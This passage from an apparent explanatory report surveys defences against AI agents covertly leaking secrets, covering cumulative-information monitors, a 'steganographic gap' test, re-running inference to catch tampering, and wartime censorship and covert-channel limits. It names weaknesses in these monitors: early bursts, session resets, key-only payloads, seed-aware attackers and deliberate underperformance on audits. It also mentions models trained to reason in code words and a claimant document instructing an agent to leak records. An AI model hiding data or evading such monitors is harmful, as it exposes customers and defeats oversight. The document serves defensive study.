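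An agent can also leak a secret so slowly that no single message looks suspicious. Chauhan and Revankar tried to catch this with a monitor that estimates, after every answer, how much the answer helps to tell the real secret from 16 decoys. The monitor adds up these estimates over the conversation and blocks it when the total reaches 10 bits.

They tested it on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, with small leaks in four to eight of the turns.

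| Method | Conversations caught | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search, each turn | 0% | 0% |
| Canary scanner | 6% | 0% |
| LlamaGuard, each turn | 12% | 4% |
| Running total | 90% | 0% |

The running total typically triggered the alarm around the ninth turn. Catching 45 of 50 conversations is compatible with a true detection rate of about 78% to 97%. Chauhan and Revankar wrote the test conversations themselves, so the rate against real attackers could be outside that range.

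The method is unsuited to sudden leaks. With 16 decoys, the most that one answer can add is:

log₂(17) ≈ 4.1 bits

Two answers can add at most 8.2 bits, so the monitor can't block a conversation before the third answer. In the test, it missed conversations that had early leaks and ended before the total reached the limit. Starting a new conversation also resets the total, unless the organisation keeps count across sessions.

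The total has a more basic weakness for the insurer, because it includes only leakage that the monitor can recognise. An answer carrying a payload that nobody can detect without the key will seem unrelated to the secret, so the monitor would add about zero to the total each time, even if the answers together leaked the whole secret.

### What the message does for its receiver

A person would be very unlikely to try a fake login without the leaked data. Anwar and colleagues turned this general idea into a measurement. They reason that people hide messages for a purpose, so a hidden message should help a receiver who can decode it more than one who can't.

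The test gives the same message to two equally able agents, only one of which can decode it. It measures how well each of them does a task with the message and without it:

benefit = score with the message − score without it

steganographic gap = benefit to the agent that can decode − benefit to the agent that cannot

In one experiment, models had to track whether a coin showed heads or tails after a series of flips. Anwar and colleagues had trained some of them to reason in private code words. Reading one model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of a model that knew half the code words by 37 points. The gap was therefore:

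52 − 37 = 15 points

Dividing by the decoder's benefit gives 15/52, so about 29% of the useful information in the reasoning was unavailable to the other model. When the other model knew none of the code words, the figure was 92%.

The measure also changed as expected in other experiments. When the researchers scrambled a growing share of the words in a model's reasoning, the gap for an equally able reader rose smoothly from 0 to 1. When they trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, more training produced a larger gap. Giving the reader more time to think reduced the gap, because the reader sometimes worked out the cipher.

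The method can also distinguish hidden signals from open ones. In a further experiment, a model summarised loan applications in a more positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality. This model and an ordinary one each correctly predicted about 88% of the loan decisions from the application and its summary, so there was no positive gap. The summaries were biased, but any capable reader could detect the bias from their tone.

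The auditor has to choose a task that depends on the hidden information. In one experiment that scrambled words but left numbers readable, the gap was close to zero for solving maths problems and large for finding a particular kind of remark. An insurer that tested for leaked diagnoses could therefore miss a leaked password. The model being tested might also do badly on purpose to make the gap look smaller.

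In principle, this approach could detect hidden messages that reading can't, because a message that looks normal may still help a receiver who has the key. But these experiments simulated hidden messages with ciphers, code words and tone, so they don't show how well the method works against a payload that leaves no trace in the text.

Applying it to an unknown outsider is much harder. Anwar and colleagues list three conditions for using it. The auditor must be able to copy the message and show it to both agents, which is easy with a claims report. The auditor must also be able to test the receiver's response safely, and the effect must appear during the test. But the insurer can't ask a thief to answer questions with and without the report, and a thief might wait months before using the data.

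The insurer could use a second copy of its own agent in place of the thief. This might work if a tampered model can decode its own messages, but a model may learn to encode something it can't decode. In the loan experiment, neither model could recover the applicant's nationality from the summary, although nationality had influenced the tone. A copy of the agent also won't help if only the outsider has the key.

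The steganographic gap is therefore better suited to checking a model's own reasoning, or messages between agents that the same organisation controls. It doesn't require access to activations, so customers of a closed model can use it if they can see the reasoning or messages. For the insurer's outbound reports, a fake login is a cruder but more practical test.

### Running the model again

A trusted server can check an agent's words by running the same model again. The original serving system uses random numbers to choose tokens, and a starting value called a seed fixes those numbers. With the same prompt and seed, the trusted server can work out which token should have come next at each point. If someone has altered the original system to hide data, some of the agent's tokens will be different.

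*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, designed to stop thieves from smuggling out a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The check can also expose other hidden data. The trusted server checks a random sample of past answers. It can process each finished answer in one pass, which takes much less computing than writing it.

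Unlike the video, a second run isn't an exact record, because computers can round numbers slightly differently each time. This occasionally changes a token even when nobody has interfered. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* reports that, across four models, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens in innocent answers failed to match, and 41% to 87% of those answers contained at least one mismatch. The insurer therefore couldn't treat every mismatch as a leak, which leaves an attacker some room to hide data.

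Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most data that any attacker could hide in tokens the check would accept. For one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this limit was less than 0.5% of what an attacker could otherwise send. In their example, stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its summary but as 0.01% in its list of results. If the rate is per token, as the design suggests, a 20,000-token report would produce up to 200 false alarms at 1% and about two at 0.01%. The organisation would also have to decide how many suspicious tokens justify an investigation, because Rinberg and colleagues don't specify a threshold.

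### Adding up the mismatches

The 2026 paper addresses this by combining evidence from many answers. As an invented example, suppose 10% of innocent answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 2.8 after each answer with such a mismatch, and multiplies it by 0.8 after each answer without one. If nobody is hiding anything, the average multiplier is:

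0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

A score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If tampering raised the share of suspicious answers to 40%, the score would typically pass 200 after about 20 answers.

The real monitor uses the same threshold of 200. Its designers limit the chance of it ever raising a false alarm to 1%, allowing for errors in measuring the innocent rate, as long as the model, software and mix of requests stay the same. False alarms therefore don't accumulate as they do when a detector tests each report separately.

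They tested the monitor on 1,000 simulated sequences of 250 answers for each model and type of attack. It caught every attack by someone who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed and hid much less data were harder to catch. The table shows the results at the highest leakage rate tested for these attackers, and its last column applies that rate to a thirty-page report.

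| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers | Hidden bits in a 20,000-token report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% | About 710 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.047 | 100% | About 950 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% | About 930 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% | About 610 |

At all four rates, a single report could carry a 512-bit encryption key. Detection might also come too late to protect the key. With Qwen3-32B, the alarm typically came after 30 answers of about 450 tokens each, by which time the attacker would have sent about 640 bits.

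Re-running the model defends well against the slow theft of a database but poorly against the theft of a single key. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 10-megabyte customer database would take more than 130,000 thirty-page reports, compared with about 4,000 at one bit per token.

### Who can run the check?

The check requires the model's weights, the seeds, trustworthy logs of every request and answer, and a checking server that the attacker hasn't compromised. The provider of a closed model could arrange all this, and so could an insurer that runs an open model itself. A customer of a closed model normally has neither the weights nor the seeds, so they would have to ask whether the provider runs the check.

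Customers of some closed models already have a little protection. In the 2026 experiments, the receiver needed the model's token probabilities to decode the message, and several large providers don't supply them. This blocks the attack as tested, but the researchers note that an attacker could use a slower method that needs only the text.

A second run exposes tampering only if the trusted server runs an untampered model. Rinberg and colleagues point out that their check offers no defence when the model is intended to leak. If someone altered the model before the provider made its trusted copy, both versions would produce the same tokens and the report would pass. Probes might catch such tampering, so an organisation with full access has good reason to use both probes and a second run.

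Neither check is designed for an agent that follows an outsider's instructions when its model and serving system haven't been tampered with. If a claimant used a document to instruct the insurer's agent to put customer records in its report, the trusted server would process the same document and generate matching tokens, even though the report contained a leak.

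## How do high-security organisations limit leaks that review cannot catch?

Organisations that guard valuable secrets generally assume that some hidden messages will get past their reviewers, so they restrict where messages can go and how much they can carry. Wartime censors applied such limits to letters and cables, and computer security engineers later quantified them. The limits work well against the theft of a large database but poorly against theft of a password or an encryption key. The best way to protect such a small secret is to keep it from the agent.

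### Flowers, chess games and knitting instructions

The US Office of Censorship, set up in December 1941 after the attack on Pearl Harbor, had rules covering everything that crossed the border. Its *U.S. Censorship Regulations* (1943) defined a "communication" broadly enough to include carrier pigeons and word of mouth. An insurer that reviews its AI agent's reports but not the agent's web requests has a much narrower rule.

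The censors also had more options than a manager who can only approve or reject. *The War on Words* (McDaniel, 1972), a thesis based partly on interviews with former officials, lists eight things a cable censor could do with a message: pass it, suppress it, delay it, paraphrase it, delete part of it, cancel it, return it for correction or refer it to the chief cable censor. Delaying or paraphrasing a message can limit a leak even when the censor has noticed nothing. News of a ship's departure loses its value if it arrives late, and rewording may destroy a code that depends on exact words.

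Censors banned some kinds of message. In August 1943 the US and British authorities stopped people from cabling orders for flowers across the Atlantic, because the type, number or colour of the flowers could be a private code. Other rules banned chess games, students' grades and knitting instructions from international mail. The Evening Post's *U.S. Censorship* (1942) reports a ban on mailing confirmation copies of telegrams, since someone might disguise useful information as a routine confirmation. The flower ban meant that censors didn't have to judge whether each order was a code, but it also blocked genuine orders.

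Trade still had to continue, so the censors made exceptions. Firms could use nine approved commercial codes if each message began with an abbreviation identifying the code. Some banks could also add "test words" to show that a message was genuine. Test words could still carry hidden information, because only the sender and the receiver knew what they meant.

Postal censors checked the addresses on an envelope against a watch list before opening it. According to McDaniel, attention to addresses exposed Ernest Lehmitz, a German agent on Staten Island. In February 1942 censors intercepted a letter from New York to a suspicious address in Bilbao, Spain, and found a message in invisible ink. They then watched for the writer's other letters, and the FBI eventually identified Lehmitz by his handwriting.

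Another case came to light because a letter about a broken doll went to a wrong address in Buenos Aires. The post office there sent it back to the return address in Seattle, but the woman who lived at that address had never written it. She took it to the FBI, whose investigation led to Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer who had been using prearranged words as a code.

The censors had false alarms too. Many American boys wrote to their friends in fruit juice, which worked as invisible ink. Investigators couldn't tell these letters from a spy's without following up, so FBI agents had to explain the censorship rules to the boys' parents.

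Fiset (2001), in *Return to Sender*, reports that at the peak in September 1942, more than 10,000 employees opened nearly a million items of overseas mail a week, or only about 100 each. McDaniel reports that more than a million letters a day passed through the censorship stations. If both figures are right, the censors opened roughly one letter in seven.

US officials limited how much mail civilians in detention camps could send, initially to two letters a week of up to 24 lines each, plus a few short postcards. Fiset explains that the limits were meant to keep censors from being overwhelmed, and officials temporarily tightened them when censors fell behind. Limiting a letter's length also limits how much hidden data it can carry. An insurer could similarly limit the length and number of its agent's reports to what its managers can read.

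British censors returned objectionable letters to people writing to prisoners of war. The senders had to rewrite the whole letter, because deleting words was not enough, according to a slip in the IBCC Digital Archive's *Prisoner of war mail returned by censor*. Having the manager send back reports for correction makes less sense as a defence against a tampered agent, because the agent chooses the new wording and can hide the same data again.

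It is hard to know how well wartime censorship worked. The official history reported no case in which an enemy sank or damaged a merchant ship because of an intercepted communication. McDaniel notes that this statement was cautiously worded and that officials had reasons not to blame losses on the censors. As with hidden payloads, a lack of known cases is weak evidence that none occurred.

### A speed limit for leaks

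The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book, set numerical limits on leaks from computers. It appeared in 1983 and became a department standard in 1985. It rated covert channels by how many bits per second they could carry. It considered anything above 100 high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system that can leak data as fast as it displays text should not be called secure. A channel below 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system was also supposed to be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit every ten seconds.

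The Orange Book standard tolerated slow leaks because closing them could be expensive. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains how to find a system's covert channels and estimate their speed. The estimate has to assume ideal conditions for the thief, with no interference and no other programs running. In two worked examples from the same small computer, one channel could carry about 48 bits per second and the other about 0.5, so only the second was slow enough to be acceptable under the Orange Book.

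Engineers could then eliminate a channel, slow it down or monitor its use. They could eliminate one by stopping programs from sharing a resource such as memory, but some of the memory might then go unused while other programs needed more. They could slow one down by adding noise or delays. Making the clock that programs read slightly unpredictable reduced one system's performance by 5–6%. Running extra programs to create interference could cut the speed of typical channels by up to about 75%, but it also slowed legitimate work.

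Some fixes had almost no drawbacks. Gligor describes a channel that relied on the system numbering its running programs in order. Assigning the numbers at random could almost eliminate the channel, and the programs worked just as well. The insurer could similarly let trusted software, instead of the agent, decide details that don't matter to a report's readers, such as the order of rows in a table or the format of dates.

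What a speed limit achieves depends on the size of the secret:

time to leak = size in bits ÷ bits per second

| Secret | At 100 bits per second | At 1 bit per second | At 1 bit every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption key | 2.6 seconds | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 43 minutes |
| 10-megabyte customer database | 9 days | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 1-terabyte archive | 2,500 years | 250,000 years | 2.5 million years |

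At the Orange Book's acceptable rate, a thief could steal a key within minutes but would need about 250,000 years to steal the archive. To make stealing the key take a year, the insurer would have to slow the channel to about one bit every 34 hours. Few useful systems could meet that limit, so capping capacity protects only large secrets.

Even a channel's speed can be a misleading measure of how much it can leak. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, point out that engineers usually measured a channel by its capacity, which is its long-run average rate. They describe an imaginary channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first moment and only noise after that. Its long-run average is zero, even though it can leak a 100-bit secret in that first moment.

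In another of their examples, each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before it. The average after n bits is:

n ÷ (2ⁿ − 1)

This also approaches zero as n grows, yet the first four bits take only 15 units of time. The second channel is less worrying for the insurer, because sending a 256-bit key through it would take longer than the age of the universe at any realistic speed. But an engineer who knew only that both channels had zero capacity couldn't tell which one was dangerous. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion", which considers capacity, the length of the message and how accurately it arrives.

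*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes systems that fail if they leak a small, fixed amount of information from those that fail only if they leak continuously at a high enough rate. The insurer has both kinds of secret. One leaked key could open its whole database, while a competitor would need a steady supply of data to follow its claims from day to day.

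Moskowitz and Kang also doubted that engineers could ever remove covert channels completely from many practical systems. Their example is a database in which a less secret part sends data to a more secret part. The more secret part can leak information through the timing of its confirmations that data arrived. Removing the confirmations closes that channel, but then the sender can't detect whether the data arrived. A payroll system built this way could reset an employee's hours without any confirmation that the pay had been calculated.

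### Passing files between classified networks

Governments face a similar problem to the insurer's when they move documents from a secret network to a less secret one. They use a cross domain solution, a set of filters and controls that every transfer must pass through. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019, last updated in 2021) advises organisations to block everything by default and let through only data that meets rules set in advance. The system should convert files to a standard format where possible, check them against a description of what they should contain, and act when the size or number of transfers exceeds a threshold.

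The Directorate expects a system that handles complex files to reduce how much a thief can send, but doesn't promise that it will stop hidden messages, because of the "effectively unlimited methods for encoding hidden data". It adds that searching for forbidden words will not stop deliberate theft.

The Directorate's guidance also warns that reviewers are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they can get worse as documents become longer or more frequent. This fits the experiments on rarity and length, although the Directorate gives no detection rates. It wants the person approving a release to know the subject and to see any hidden content that software can reveal.

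US military rules give the reviewer a more limited role. ATO Pathways' online copy of the *Application Layer Gateway (ALG) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* calls for human review when software can't decide fully automatically, or as an addition to the filters. The rule exists because filters make mistakes in marginal cases. The transfer can't proceed until the reviewer responds, and approved data must still pass any remaining filters. In the insurer's arrangement, by contrast, the manager's approval is the last step before the report leaves.

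The two countries' rules differ on what the reviewer should look at. Under the US rule, the system displays the data as the program that created it would. This helps a reviewer judge the meaning of a report, but a word processor normally doesn't show invisible characters or deleted text. The Australian rule is better for finding those because it reveals hidden content. An insurer could easily do both by giving the manager the normal report and a list of anything the normal view conceals. Neither would reveal a payload encoded in the choice of ordinary words.

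New Zealand puts more emphasis on how the networks connect. According to GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), part of the government's security manual, a secret network must not send data directly to an unclassified one. Two-way connections need a separate path for each direction, with one-way devices called diodes. These connections generally carry only highly structured formal messages. Designated people must authorise every export, and the system must log it.

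A diode prevents an outsider from using the outgoing path to send instructions back, and the separate paths make each flow easier to control. But a diode wouldn't stop a hidden payload that travels in the permitted direction. If the insurer later finds out that someone tampered with its agent, it can at least use the log to list the reports that might have carried data and replace any passwords the agent could have read.

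These measures are expensive. The Australian guidance says running costs are likely to be well above those of other systems of similar size, partly because the work needs specialists and security-cleared staff. It suggests that organisations first consider whether they can avoid adding a connection by changing how they work. Few insurers would pay for military-grade equipment to send out a claims report, but they could routinely ask whether each transfer is necessary at little cost.

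File conversion also gives the insurer only limited protection. The Australian guidance recommends it mainly for files entering a secret network, where it can disable malicious software. Converting a report to plain text leaves every word in place, so any data hidden in the wording survives.

### Limits on what leaves an AI company

AI companies have their own secret to protect, the weights of their models. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The weights are so large that a thief would have to send an unusual amount of data, which gives the company a chance to notice and block the transfer.

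As an illustration, using speeds that are not Anthropic's, a connection of 1 gigabit per second can send a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours, while one of 10 megabits per second takes about nine days. But even at the lower speed, a 10-megabyte customer database leaves in eight seconds and a key almost instantly. A speed limit that protects the company's model would therefore not protect the insurer's customers.

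The insurer would need to limit the text itself. At one bit per token, leaking the 10-megabyte database takes about 4,000 thirty-page reports, so with a limit of ten reports a day the theft would take 400 days. That gives the insurer time to discover the tampering by other means. A 256-bit key would still fit on the first page of the first report. To prevent that, the insurer would have to limit the agent to fewer than 256 tokens in total, or about a paragraph.

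A limit also helps only if it covers every route data could leave by. An agent limited to ten reports can still leak any amount of data if its web requests are unlimited.

### What each measure costs and leaves open

The insurer has four main ways to reduce leaks without having to recognise them.

| Measure | Main cost | Leaks it can stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting destinations | Keeping a list of approved recipients and sites | Requests to an attacker's server | Data hidden in messages to approved recipients |
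| Fixed output formats | Loss of explanation and detail | Most data hidden in wording or layout | The choice of answers, and any free-text box |
| Rewriting before release | Extra computing and new errors to check for | Data that depends on exact words or formatting | Data carried by the facts themselves |
| Keeping secrets from the agent | Setting up access for each task | Any leak of data the agent never receives | Data the agent needs for its work |

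Restricting where agents can send data is probably the best place to start, because it is fairly cheap and blocks the route that most of the published attacks used. If Copilot or Grok had been limited to a short list of approved servers, an attacker would have had to collect the data from one of them, which isn't always difficult. The coding agents that exposed 13,000 screenshots posted them on GitHub, a site that many developers would have to approve. The reinsurer is also an approved recipient of the claims report, and it might publish parts of the report or employ the thief.

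A fixed format limits the number of different messages an agent can send, and this makes its maximum capacity easy to calculate. Suppose the insurer replaces the thirty-page report with a form that has ten questions and eight possible answers to each. The form can carry at most:

log₂(8¹⁰) = 30 bits

That limit holds even if the agent ignores the truth and chooses every answer to carry hidden data. A 256-bit key would need nine forms. Lampson's remedy for the bill would lower the limit. If trusted software can work out the right answers to nine of the questions from the claims records, the agent can manipulate only the tenth. The form's capacity then falls to 3 bits, and the key would need 86 forms.

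The calculation covers only the form's contents. An agent that chooses when to submit the form can also convey information through the timing, so the insurer should send the forms on a fixed schedule. A more serious drawback is that the reinsurer may have asked for thirty pages because it wants an explanation of the year's claims. Adding even one comment box of a few hundred words for that explanation would restore much of the capacity for hidden data that the form removed.

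The insurer could keep the explanation by having a separate model, with no access to customer records, rewrite the agent's draft report. In Metere's tests, altering the text destroyed the known kinds of hidden data, and rewriting whole sentences would probably be at least as disruptive to a payload that depends on exact words. But the rewriting model has to be trustworthy. If the same attacker has altered the system that runs it, the new version could carry a payload as easily as the draft.

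A rewrite also has to preserve the report's meaning, so it can't remove a signal that is part of that meaning. A censor who paraphrased an order for flowers still had to say which flowers to deliver, which may be why the censors banned such orders instead. An agent might convey something by choosing which claims to use as examples, and a faithful rewrite would keep those examples. The amount of data is probably small, but it could be enough for a short secret.

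Rewriting also introduces mistakes. An insurer may have "approved" a claim but not yet "paid" it, and a model varying the wording could confuse the two. The manager would need to review the rewritten version, since that is the one that gets sent out. Software could check that the figures in both versions match, but a careful reader would still need to check for changes in meaning.

Of the four measures, only keeping secrets from the agent protects small secrets as well as large ones. An agent that has never received an encryption key can't hide it in a report, however skilled the attacker is, so this protection doesn't depend on reviewers noticing anything.

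An agent may not need to see passwords or keys to do its work. It can ask a separate program to fetch the claims data, and that program can log in with a password the agent never sees. The program must keep the password out of its replies and error messages. A settings file full of working keys, like those in the Claude Code leak, should be stored where the agent can't read it.

Customer records are harder to withhold, because the agent needs some of them to do its job. But it often needs far less data than it gets, as in the *AgentLeak* scenarios, and someone has to decide what each task requires. An organisation can decide this once for a report it sends every year. For an assistant that answers unpredictable requests, someone would have to decide again for each task, and employees might respond by giving it access to everything.

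The insurer's report is mostly about totals, so the agent may not need individual records. Trusted software could calculate the number and cost of claims by region and illness, and give the agent only the results. It would also have to merge very small groups, because they can identify a customer even without a name. The agent could still hide data in its thirty pages, but not customers' names or policy numbers, because it would never receive them.
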